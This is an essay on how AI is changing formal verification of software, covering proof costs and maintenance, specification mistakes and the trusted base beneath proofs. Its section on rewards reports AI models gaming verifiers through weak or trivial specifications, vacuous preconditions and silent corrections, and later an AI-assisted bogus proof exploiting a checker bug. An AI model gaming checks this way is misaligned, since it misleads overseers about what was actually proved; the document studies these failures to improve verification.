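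Cheaper AI labor should solve most of the interface problem. An AI could write a layer that accepts OpenSSL's function calls and passes them to miTLS, then prove that the layer behaves correctly. It could also rewrite the generated code in a company's preferred style. Reproducing OpenSSL's undocumented quirks would be harder, because people who rely on them may not realize it.

AI may remove the performance problem altogether. Verified Garbage (2026) describes an experimental cryptographic library that AI models wrote entirely in assembly, the human-readable form of machine instructions. Programmers usually avoid assembly because it is hard to review. Proofs in Lean show that each routine in the library computes what its specification says and that its running time does not depend on secrets, so the models can use complicated optimizations without making the code less safe.

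The library runs on six processor families and covers every algorithm that a widely used Python cryptography package needs. Its developers report that it performs exceptionally well on some algorithms compared with OpenSSL and Amazon's library. They also wrote a component that lets rustls, an existing TLS library in Rust, use the new code. The library therefore addresses speed and incompatible interfaces, the two obstacles that held back CompCert and miTLS.

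AI can also speed up ordinary code without losing its guarantees. Fonseca reports that Harmonic's agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. If such results become common, companies may adopt proved code for its speed and also gain security.

### Keeping the proofs up to date

A proof covers one version of a program, and many programs change every week. In 2026 Signal published a numbered release of libsignal about every two weeks. DeepMind's team needed four weeks for its proofs, and Signal would typically publish two more releases in that time.

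Repairing an existing proof should be much quicker than writing a new one. If a programmer changes a function but not its specification, the proofs of its callers still apply, and the agents only need to prove that function again. Changing an invariant can affect far more proofs, as seL4's developers found when one new feature required about a person-year of repairs.

Proofs about machine code can also break easily. Adding a single instruction can move everything after it to a different address, and updating the compiler can change nearly every function even if the source code stays the same. Agents can make the proofs easier to repair by writing them so that they do not depend on exact addresses, but they may still have to match each old instruction to a new one.

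Security patches show how much repair work there could be. Determinate Systems, which maintains security-patched packages for Nix, fixed 3,057 known vulnerabilities in the 30 days to 18 November 2026, or about 100 a day, according to its *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard*. Some updates probably included several fixes, so there may have been fewer new versions than fixes. But a fix in a shared library also changes every program that has the library built in.

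The company shipped about 63% of those fixes within three days of starting work on them. If a proof takes a week to repair, a rule against shipping unproved code would leave users exposed for longer. A sensible owner would ship an urgent fix first and prove it afterwards. Until then, the most recently changed code would run without a proof, and it may be the most likely to contain a new mistake.

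Better AI would shorten this gap, perhaps to minutes. Proof checking would then make up a larger part of the delay, though shorter proofs and better-organized lemmas would speed it up. Maintenance is therefore mainly a problem of cost and speed, and more capable AI can improve both. As verification removes bugs, there should also be fewer emergency fixes to prove.

### Old languages and devices that nobody updates

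Before an AI can prove anything about source code, its tools need a mathematical definition of the programming language. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, has many versions. The developers of one COBOL compiler warn that a compiler that accepted only the complete 1985 standard would fail on most existing COBOL, because every vendor added its own features. Researchers who attempted a formal definition in the 1990s said theirs covered 40% of the language.

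AI could write a separate definition for each version of COBOL and test it by running many small programs on the vendor's compiler. But at ten cents a line, proofs for 800 billion lines of COBOL would still cost $80 billion. In many cases, the people who knew what the programs were for have also left.

Newer code can be much easier for tools to handle. In *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, the verification company Runtime Verification ran all 92,000 lines of Rust in the Linux kernel through software that translates Rust into a form Lean can use. None of the failures came from a feature of the language. Of the 28 failures to translate a whole package, 27 happened because the tools had no stand-ins for the kernel functions the code calls.

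Writing those stand-ins once would allow most of the remaining Rust to be translated, but the translated code would still have to be proved correct. The company's main theorem covers a fragment of Binder, a driver that lets Android apps communicate, and it assumes one unproved fact about the sizes of data types. Rust also makes up only about 0.2% of the kernel, and nearly all the rest is C.

Devices that nobody updates, such as old internet routers, present a different problem. An AI could analyze a router's machine code without having the source, but if the code has a bug, it can't be proved secure, and someone has to install a corrected version. Many devices accept an update only if it carries a digital signature made with the manufacturer's secret key. If the manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody has the key, even a more intelligent AI could not produce a valid signature. Other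 devices have no way to receive updates at all.

The owner could replace the router or put a proved filter between it and the internet, but either way would have to know about the problem and spend money on it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may help with newer products. From December 2027 it will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities in connected products throughout a support period, but most of its requirements will not apply to devices sold earlier.

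Power stations, water systems and hospitals can be slow to install updates. A hospital that cannot interrupt its equipment may postpone an important patch, and is even more likely to postpone replacing the software completely. Better evidence that the new version behaves like the old one could shorten the delay, but the hospital would still need a spare machine to use during the change.

### Who pays

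Much of the world's most widely copied code is open source. If one company pays to prove OpenSSL correct, its competitors benefit just as much, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding. The project's maintainers would do much of the work and get little of the benefit.

Lower costs make free-riding less of a problem because one rich organization can pay for everyone. The essay on cyber resilience says that the OpenAI Foundation alone will commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient. A $134 million project could fit within that budget, while a $17 billion one would probably need several governments. If a proof costs $500, a company that relies on the library might buy it without worrying about who else benefits.

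Even with enough money, maintainers have to decide whether to accept the patches that make the theorems true. The October experiment produced patches for hundreds of bugs. A proof of which inputs a patch affects leaves the maintainer much less to judge. If the maintainer still rejects the patch, users must choose between the official version without a proof and a separate version with one. Someone would have to maintain the separate version for as long as people use it.

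Owners also need a reason to act when their bugs harm other people, and liability law can provide one by making them pay for the damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A producer can be liable for injuries, damaged property or destroyed private data caused by a defect, even if the producer was not careless.

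The directive could make proofs more attractive, although it does not require them. Producers can usually avoid liability if they show that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. This defence would be harder to use if an AI could have found the bug for a few hundred dollars. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so it would put pressure on companies that build such software into their products rather than on volunteers.

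A few purchasing and safety rules already reward formal methods. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying product security, which many governments use when buying equipment. Their highest level requires a formally verified design. In aviation, the DO-333 standard lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. Such rules help explain why specialist industries adopted verification before ordinary software companies did.

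Governments could extend this approach to more of what they buy, for example by requiring a proof of memory safety for any program that handles data from untrusted sources. Cheap AI makes such a requirement more reasonable, since suppliers could meet it without hiring scarce experts. It would still take a political decision, and officials would have to specify which properties must be proved, because a supplier paid for any proof would have an incentive to prove whatever is easiest.

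## Who decides what the code should do

A proof requirement is only as good as the specifications that code is proved against. Kleppmann predicted that writing specifications would become the hard part once proofs were easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think this has already happened. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before an AI can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the program can run out of memory, and which operations another part of the program can interrupt. If those decisions are wrong, the AI could still produce a valid proof that the queue meets its specification.

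Whether writing specifications is now what limits verification depends on the property being proved. Claude's proofs that code won't crash needed almost no new specifications, because existing fuzz tests served as specifications. Proving that a program does what its owner wants requires writing much more specification, and people make mistakes even in very short ones.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

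Suppose a sorting function's specification requires only that each number in the output be at most the next one. Given the list [1, 6, 7, 2], the function should return [1, 2, 6, 7], but a function that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes this specification as a mistake that many newcomers to verification make.

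The missing condition is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. In Dafny, the full postcondition takes two lines:

```
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |output| - 1 ==> output[i] <= output[i+1]
ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats, so the function can no longer drop or add numbers. If the second line instead required the output to equal the input, the specification would be too strong, because no program could meet it unless the input was already in order.

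The two lines now determine the right output for every list of whole numbers, but they don't limit how long the program takes or what else it does. A program could satisfy both lines by trying every possible order until it found the sorted one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders, so trying a billion per second could take 77 years, and an attacker could stall a server running this program by sending it 20 numbers. The program could also copy the list to a public file before returning the right answer.

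Someone could add to the specification a limit on the number of steps the sorting function takes and a rule about which files it may touch. How much more to add depends on where the function is used. Its running time might reveal something about the data it sorts, which could matter a great deal for secret bids in an auction but would hardly matter for scores in a game.

### Where specifications come from

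Experts can define generic properties such as memory safety once for each language or processor. Isolation is almost as general, but a designer still has to decide how to partition each system.

Public standards specify what some programs should do. To try automating proofs with AI, Langley (2026, *We have proof automation now*) built a decompressor in Lean for the Zstandard format. The format's standard even prescribes how to build one of the decompressor's tables, so nobody has to ask the program's owner. But the standard is in English, and Langley had to read one section half a dozen times to understand it. Someone has to translate such a document into logic, but everyone who uses the format can then share and check the translation.

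Only the owner can settle the rest. An online shop might start with the rule that managers can refund orders. Its programmers would then need to know whether managers can refund their own purchases, how many days after a sale they can issue a refund, and whether a customer who used a discount gets back the full price. Two shops could reasonably answer these questions differently.

| Who can supply the specification | Example of a requirement | Vulnerabilities it could rule out |
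|---|---|---|
| Tool developers, once for all programs | The program never makes an invalid memory access | Buffer overflows, use of freed memory |
| Standards bodies and researchers | The program follows the published protocol | Wrong keys, acceptance of forged messages |
| The program's owner | Nobody can refund an order twice | Missing permission checks, abuse of discounts |

If *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is right that memory-safety bugs make up 70% of vulnerabilities, generic properties would cover most vulnerabilities. Microsoft and Google have reported similar shares for their own products, which contain a lot of C and C++. The share should be much lower for an online shop written in Python or Java, because those languages already prevent most memory errors. The essay also lists flawed cryptography and login bypasses, but does not estimate how common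 they are. A reasonable guess is that generic properties cover most vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers but a minority in business software, where many of the remaining vulnerabilities depend on rules that only the owner can state.

New protocols can also lack a usable specification. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that some audit clients have no complete specification and no precise description of the attacker. Cryptographers may have defined a property such as secrecy in general, but the client still has to define it for its particular protocol.

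### Mistakes in specifications that experts wrote

In 2024 Goldweber and colleagues examined the specifications of six open-source systems that experts had already verified. They found ten bugs, at least one in each system, and the developers confirmed them.

The specification for the encryption function in Amazon's verified encryption library restricted only some parts of the output. A function that always returned a single zero byte instead of the encrypted message would have met it. Amazon's code appeared to be correct, so its customers were probably safe, but the proof could not have caught a serious mistake like this in a later version. Similarly, the specification of two operations in a verified file server allowed them to always return an error.

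Three more bugs were in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. The specification wrongly assumed that an attacker could not forward certain signatures it had received. It also wrongly let the attacker use honest computers' signatures without having received them. These errors had cancelled out, so when Goldweber and colleagues removed the restriction on forwarding, the proof of the whole protocol failed.

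Such mistakes can reach users. In January 2022, according to Goldweber and colleagues, the blockchain project Notional Finance found that a verified program it was already running had a flaw that allowed double-spending. Part of the program's specification was vacuous, meaning it placed no real restriction on the program. Mistakes are also common in specifications that researchers publish as examples. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing* reports that automated tests flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

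In mathematics, experts usually agree on what a theorem means, but its formal statement can still differ from that meaning. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, counts 290 theorems that came with such code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw checked code with a paper could easily have assumed it did.

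Buzzard also gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People can notice a mistake like this when they fail to prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions have a highest point, one at least as high as all the others. Swapping two phrases changes the theorem to say that for every point there is one at least as high, which is true of any function because each point is as high as itself.

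Experts can spot such errors when a statement is a few lines long, but many statements are much longer. When an AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. A specification for a large business program could be even longer, and there would be no published theorem to compare it with.

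### How well AI writes specifications

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The team turned each specification into a program that checks whether an input is valid and an output correct, then ran it on the site's official tests and on inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions. The best model's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 51% to 58% for other leading models. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve with correct code.

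The team illustrates the typical errors with a binary search that must return the first position of a value in a sorted list. A specification that requires each number to be larger than the previous one would reject valid lists with repeated numbers. A specification that checks only the list's length would allow unsorted lists. Others might forbid the answer −1 when the value is missing, or accept a later position instead of the first.

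A specification can be too weak and too strong at once. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), an AI wrote a specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters unchanged. For a lower-case letter, the specification required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program could turn "a" into "Q" and still satisfy it. It also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier nevertheless accepted the real program.

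*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate. The best model produced an acceptable Rocq specification for only 28% of 164 small problems. To pass, a specification also needed an AI to prove in Rocq that it accepted a set of correct answers, and only 30% of the researchers' own expert-written specifications passed that step. The low score therefore had more to do with the difficulty of the proofs than with the quality of the specifications, and it understates the model's skill.

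*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. It found no AI-written specification that was too weak among the 108 problems its system solved. For four of those problems, earlier researchers had found weak postconditions in existing programs. The result doesn't cover the problems the system did not solve.

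All these studies used small problems with clear descriptions. Describing a large existing system is harder. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a well-known protocol called Raft, and Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Nearly all the specifications that leading models wrote were grammatically valid, but they scored only about 46% on matching the real systems.

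### Rewards for an easy theorem

Training can make these errors more likely. If an agent is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its work, it gets the same reward for proving an empty theorem as for proving a difficult one. Training reinforces whatever gets rewarded, so the agent can learn to prove empty theorems without intending to deceive anyone.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) trained a small model to write verified Dafny programs. Its score on unseen problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the gain came from what Tan calls specification hacking. The model had learned to exploit weak postconditions and helper functions that gave away the answer, instead of writing the programs the problems asked for. When Tan removed the flawed and trivial tasks and trained again, the score peaked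 at about 25% and ended at 9.7%. Part of the drop came from the remaining tasks being harder, but the first score had clearly overstated the model's ability.

If the agent also writes the specification, it can write one that requires nothing of the program. The training scheme in *SpecRL* (2026) originally gave partial credit, so a postcondition of "true", which every program meets, could score higher than a meaningful specification that the verifier failed to prove. The revised scheme gives no reward for such trivial specifications or for changing the program.

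An agent can also make a theorem trivially true by choosing a precondition that nothing satisfies. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from Cornish and colleagues' *FaithformBench* (2026), in which an AI had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The AI declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The false claim became provable because there was no value of x that could contradict it.

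This kind of silent correction can hide a person's mistake from them. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 out of 117 incorrect ones. Lean would not accept some of the students' errors, so the AI fixed them, even though it was told to preserve them. A shop owner who asked for a contradictory refund rule might likewise get a consistent one and never learn that the AI had chosen how to resolve the contradiction.

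### Checking the statement

One remedy is to settle the statement to be proved before the AI starts on the proof, as DeepMind did for Signal. Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, and nobody can yet explain why it works, but Lean's mathematical library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) calls this the proof's strongest point, because proving a slightly different statement is the most common way to get a misleading proof past a checker.

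Locking a statement prevents tampering but doesn't fix any weakness it already has. The postconditions that Tan's model exploited, for example, were weak before the model started. People therefore also need ways to test a specification.

Goldweber and colleagues' tool makes small changes to a specification, such as tightening a condition, and reruns the existing proof. If the proof still succeeds, the program meets a stricter specification than the one its developers wrote. The tool then shows the developers what behavior the original allows but the stricter version forbids, and they decide whether they meant to allow it. For the file server, this revealed that the specification allowed two operations to always return an error. But the tool gave no warning when the researchers tried it on the faulty sorting specification with a correct program.

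They caught the sorting mistake by testing particular cases. A developer can ask the verifier to show that the specification forbids [] as the output for [1, 6, 7, 2]. If the specification allows it, the developer has found a bug in the specification without writing a sorting program. An AI could generate thousands of such cases, including plausible wrong outputs. It could also put a deliberate bug in a program and try to prove that the program meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. DeepMind tested its specifications in a similar way by putting two old bugs back into Signal's code.

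Independent sources can also help reveal gaps in a specification. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu compare a program's specification with its code and tests, since all three should reflect the same business requirements. If the code and tests forbid a second refund but the specification does not, whoever wrote the specification probably forgot the rule.

Reviews by another AI are less reliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests caught. If two judges made independent mistakes at that rate, about 7% of those specifications would get past both. Models with similar training probably make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be higher.

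### What a superintelligent AI could settle

A superintelligent AI could probably write a formal version of a clear request far more accurately than today's models. It could also help people work out what they want. Suppose a shop's draft rule lets any manager refund any order. The AI could point out that a manager might buy a laptop, refund the order and keep the laptop. If the owner then bans managers from refunding their own orders, the AI could warn that two managers might refund each other's. The owner might accept that risk, because the shop has only two managers and somebody must be able to refund their orders.

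Such questions can narrow the choice quickly. If each yes-or-no answer ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, 20 answers would pick one rule out of about a million. The method works only if the right rule is among the million and the owner's answers are consistent. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says that AI can help formalize what people want, but people still need to know what that is. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* calls this difficulty the "elicitation and validation problem" and says someone should fund an organization to work on it.

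People asked to write a specification may not agree on what one is. *Research Report* (2024) describes introducing verification to developers of blockchain programs. Experienced developers held three different views of what a specification is, so they wrote different kinds, which left the overall guarantee fragmented.

Owners also need good reason to trust the AI's account of what they want. If one AI writes a 20,000-line specification and summarizes it in English, the owner could approve the wrong specification even if the summary is accurate, and a misleading summary could hide something harmful. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that an AI trained for long enough against any imperfect check will inevitably exploit it, so the checks have to improve along with the AI. A superintelligent AI could be very good at finding wording that people approve but misunderstand.

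The owner can get some protection without reading the whole specification. They could write a few short statements, such as "no manager can refund their own order", and require a machine-checked proof that each follows from the specification. Other AI systems, preferably from different developers, could search for consequences that the owner had not thought to forbid. The specification could still be wrong in ways that the owner did not anticipate and those systems did not find.

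More intelligence helps least when people want incompatible things. Some governments want police to be able to read suspects' encrypted messages, while many users want only the recipient to be able to read a message. An AI could prove that no messaging app can satisfy both requirements, and could work out what each compromise would expose. Someone with authority over the app would still have to decide what it should do before the AI could prove that the code does it.

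## What every proof takes on trust

A program can fail even if its specification captures what the owner wants and a checker has accepted a proof that the code meets that specification, because the rest of the trusted base can be wrong. Unproved code, compilers, operating systems, processors and proof checkers have all failed in practice.

### Unproved code at the edges

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, reports a search for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that coordinate data across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers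 found none in the proved protocols.

In Verdi, for example, a server that crashed while replacing its saved data could lose that data. The proof assumed that saving worked, but the unproved code that did the saving had a bug.

These were research prototypes, so the bug count is weak evidence of how often mature verified software fails. The study is more useful for showing where to look for bugs. The researchers built a testing toolkit aimed only at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A small trusted base therefore also helps testers, who can concentrate on it.

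The failures Buterin collected are similar. The libcrux bug that made keys differ between machines was in wrappers, small functions that give a program access to special processor instructions. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin* (2026) also mentions a program that crashed because code outside the verified part did not handle a decryption error. An attacker might have been able to shut that program down by sending it a message that failed to decrypt.

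AI can shrink this layer by proving more of it. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, and by Zellic, include start-up code and the standard C library, which earlier projects would usually have left unproven. The proofs stop where the program makes a system call to Linux.

### Compilers, operating systems and firmware

A proof about source code relies on the compiler, and Csmith found hundreds of bugs in compilers. Proving properties of the compiled code instead avoids this reliance. Keles also points out that source-level proofs need a separate model for every programming language, while one processor model can serve programs in all languages, including routines written directly in assembly, because they all end up as the same kind of machine code.

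Where proofs stay at the level of source code, AI can help verify the compiler's rules. Move, a language for blockchain programs, has a borrow checker, which decides when a program may use or change a piece of data. According to Lean's slides, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey formalized and verified it in 27 working days with Claude's help, and estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases in the 39,000 lines, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies, and working out how to reason about function calls took two days.

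Proofs that no longer rely on the compiler still rely on the operating system. When a program requests memory from Linux, the proofs assume that Linux provides an unused block and that nothing else interferes with it. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system to search the kernel for bugs. They reported 59, which led to 38 fixes and 33 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They also demonstrated eight exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

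An attacker who can already run code on the machine could use such an exploit to read a verified messaging program's keys or overwrite its instructions. The theorem about the program would still be true, but only for a machine on which Linux behaves as the proof assumes. seL4's integrity proof rules out this kind of interference between programs, so for a system that can run on seL4, a proof can replace much of the trust in Linux.

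Firmware, the software that starts a computer, runs below the operating system. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in EDK II, the code behind the firmware of most servers. Google found the same flaw, and fixes may take months to reach users. Firmware is ordinary code, so an AI could in principle verify it too.

### Getting the processor model right

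A processor model specifies how each instruction changes memory and the registers (the processor's own small stores of data). The x86 manuals run to thousands of pages of mostly English text. Whoever writes the model can misread the manuals, the manuals can be wrong, and the chip can differ from both.

AI-written models can be wrong too, as Claude's model of Etcd was. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model of the coordination service ZooKeeper had each server keep every vote it received, but the real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one. They recommend running the model and the real system on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

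The same method works for processors. Claude has reportedly written a model of x86, which its developers tested by booting a Linux userland on it (the ordinary programs that run on top of the kernel). Running that much real software tests combinations of instructions that a short list of tests would miss. The work reportedly exposed errors in the manuals and in chips as well as in the model. But comparing a model with a chip is still testing, so it can miss a rare disagreement, just as random programs can miss a compiler bug.

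Chips have had serious bugs. In 1994 Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a table in the chip lacked a few entries, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, found a flaw, which he named Zenbleed, in some AMD processors. After a particular sequence of instructions, a register that should have contained zeros could contain data left by another program, such as a password. A proof based on AMD's manual could have shown that one program can never read another's passwords, but that conclusion would have been false on those chips.

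Chip makers already use formal verification on parts of their designs, especially arithmetic, and rely on many random tests for the whole design. A more capable AI could presumably prove much more of each design correct. Software proofs would then assume that the factory built the chip as designed, instead of assuming that the chip matches its manual.

### Correct results that leak secrets

Spectre is harder to rule out than Zenbleed, because it occurs on chips whose instructions all give the right results. Researchers made it public in January 2018. Consider this code, where an attacker can choose i:

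```
if (i < length)
    y = table[64 * data[i]];
```

Suppose a program reads `data[i]` only after checking that `i` is less than `length`. In an ordinary machine model, the program reads nothing if `i` is too large. A real processor may have to wait for `length` to arrive from memory, and to save time it predicts the result of the check and carries on. If the program has passed this check many times before, the processor predicts that it will pass again. It then reads `data[i]`, which lies outside the array and could be one byte of a secret key.

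Suppose that byte is 83. The processor then reads position 64 × 83 = 5,312 of the table. When length arrives, the processor discards y and continues as if it had never read anything. But the block of memory containing position 5,312 is now in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. The attacker times a read from each of the table's 256 blocks. Block 83 responds fastest, which reveals the byte.

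A theorem that this program never reads outside its array would be true in the model. It also seems true on the chip to anyone who looks only at registers and memory. The theorem doesn't rule out the attack because the attack relies on the cache, timing, and instructions that the chip runs and then discards, all of which the model omits.

Researchers can add some of these to a model. For ordinary timing leaks, they record a trace of every branch the program takes and every address it uses. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same trace, whatever the secrets are. HACL*'s proofs of secret independence are of this kind. Such a proof has to compare pairs of runs, and the programmer has to write code that avoids secret-dependent choices. For example, instead of testing a secret bit to choose between a and b, the program can calculate:

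```
mask = 0 - bit;
result = b ^ (mask & (a ^ b));
```

Here ^ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the secret bit is 1, the mask is all ones and the result is a. If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and the result is b. The processor performs the same steps either way. A compiler might turn these lines back into a branch, which is another reason to prove properties of the machine code.

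For Spectre, the model must also let each branch temporarily go the wrong way and record what happens before the processor corrects itself. With 10 unresolved branches there could be 1,024 combinations of predictions, so the proof needs an argument that covers all of them at once. The slowdown from protecting code can be small. Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Typing High-Speed Cryptography against Spectre v1*, protected a cryptographic library against the variant above, which slowed Kyber, a method of agreeing on keys, by less than 1% and had almost no effect on X25519. But cryptographic code is short and handles secrets in a disciplined way. Protecting a browser could slow it far more, and the proof would cover only the kinds of prediction that the model includes.

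Nobody outside the manufacturers knows every mechanism in a modern chip. The constant-time model assumes that an instruction takes the same time whatever numbers it works on, but on many processors the time for division depends on the numbers. Intel and Arm now list instructions whose timing does not depend on the data, so a proof can at least rely on the manufacturer's stated promise.

Hertzbleed, an attack published in 2022, extracted a key even from constant-time code. Many processors adjust their speed according to how much power they use, and power use depends slightly on the data, so the attack could recover the key from differences in speed. An attacker who can measure the chip's power directly has an easier task. As MEXC notes, a perfectly proved encryption scheme can still leak its key through electrical fluctuations.

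### Memory that changes by itself

Machine models also assume that reading memory never changes it. Most computers store each bit as a small electric charge, which the hardware refreshes many times a second. Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that repeatedly reading one row of cells can drain charge from its neighbours before the next refresh and change their contents. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, sometimes after only 139,000 reads.

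In 2015 researchers at Google used Rowhammer to take over Linux. They gave their own program access to all of memory by flipping bits in the tables that determine which memory a program can use. The same method could defeat seL4's isolation, because seL4 also keeps these tables in memory. An attacker could do this without a bug in seL4, by running a program that reads its own memory very quickly.

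A common type of error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. An AI could prove that this works if no more than two bits per word flip between checks, but whether an attacker can flip three depends on the physical memory. Manufacturers added defences against Rowhammer after 2014, but in 2025 researchers from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules they tested.

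### Bugs in the proof checker

Hardware attacks make a true theorem useless, but a bug in the proof checker can be worse because the theorem may be false. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug per year in the kernel that checks proofs in Rocq, then called Coq. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem rely on this kernel.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces the error to how Lean's kernel handled data types nested inside other data types. The kernel generated a simplified helper type to process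 them, and any parameter the helper did not mention disappeared before the kernel had checked it. A proof could put a meaningless expression in such a parameter and derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. That version checked the parameter that Lean missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had already fixed. The proof used an expression that Lean never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

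This weakens the usual argument for independent checkers, which applies only to accidental errors. If two checkers each accept one bogus proof in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 10,000 should get past both. But someone who knows a bug in each can construct a proof that exploits both, as this one did. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because it copied the faulty part of the official kernel's design.

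AI also helped with the repairs. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel, and it found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Triggering any of these bugs, or the Collatz one, required bypassing Lean's normal interface and using a program to send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected suggestions to forbid this because an attacker could instead write Lean's compiled files by hand, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

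A checker can also fail outside its kernel. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a piece of text. The function failed when given an astronomically large position, and Lean still displayed its usual checkmarks.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four extra kernels. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one, con-leche, that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under heavy supervision by the developer Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a structure in which all the accepted statements are true. A contradiction cannot be true in any structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. Con-leche also needs 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Lean's main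 mathematical library.

The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in the official kernel could mean the proof is wrong. But an AI would have had to exploit that bug, by accident or on purpose, while proving something else, and other kernels can recheck the proof. The theorem also assumes that set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so mathematicians must accept some assumption of this kind. They have used set theory for a century without finding a contradiction, which makes this one of the safest assumptions in the trusted base.

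A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche malfunction, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would have to get past both programs, which use different compilers and different supporting code. Lean can also run a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. There are six checks in total, and Novaknown reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all of them.

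Checking a proof with more checkers does not catch an error in the specification. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got a "proof" of the Goldbach conjecture to pass six kernel checks, even though its formal statement differed subtly from the conjecture.

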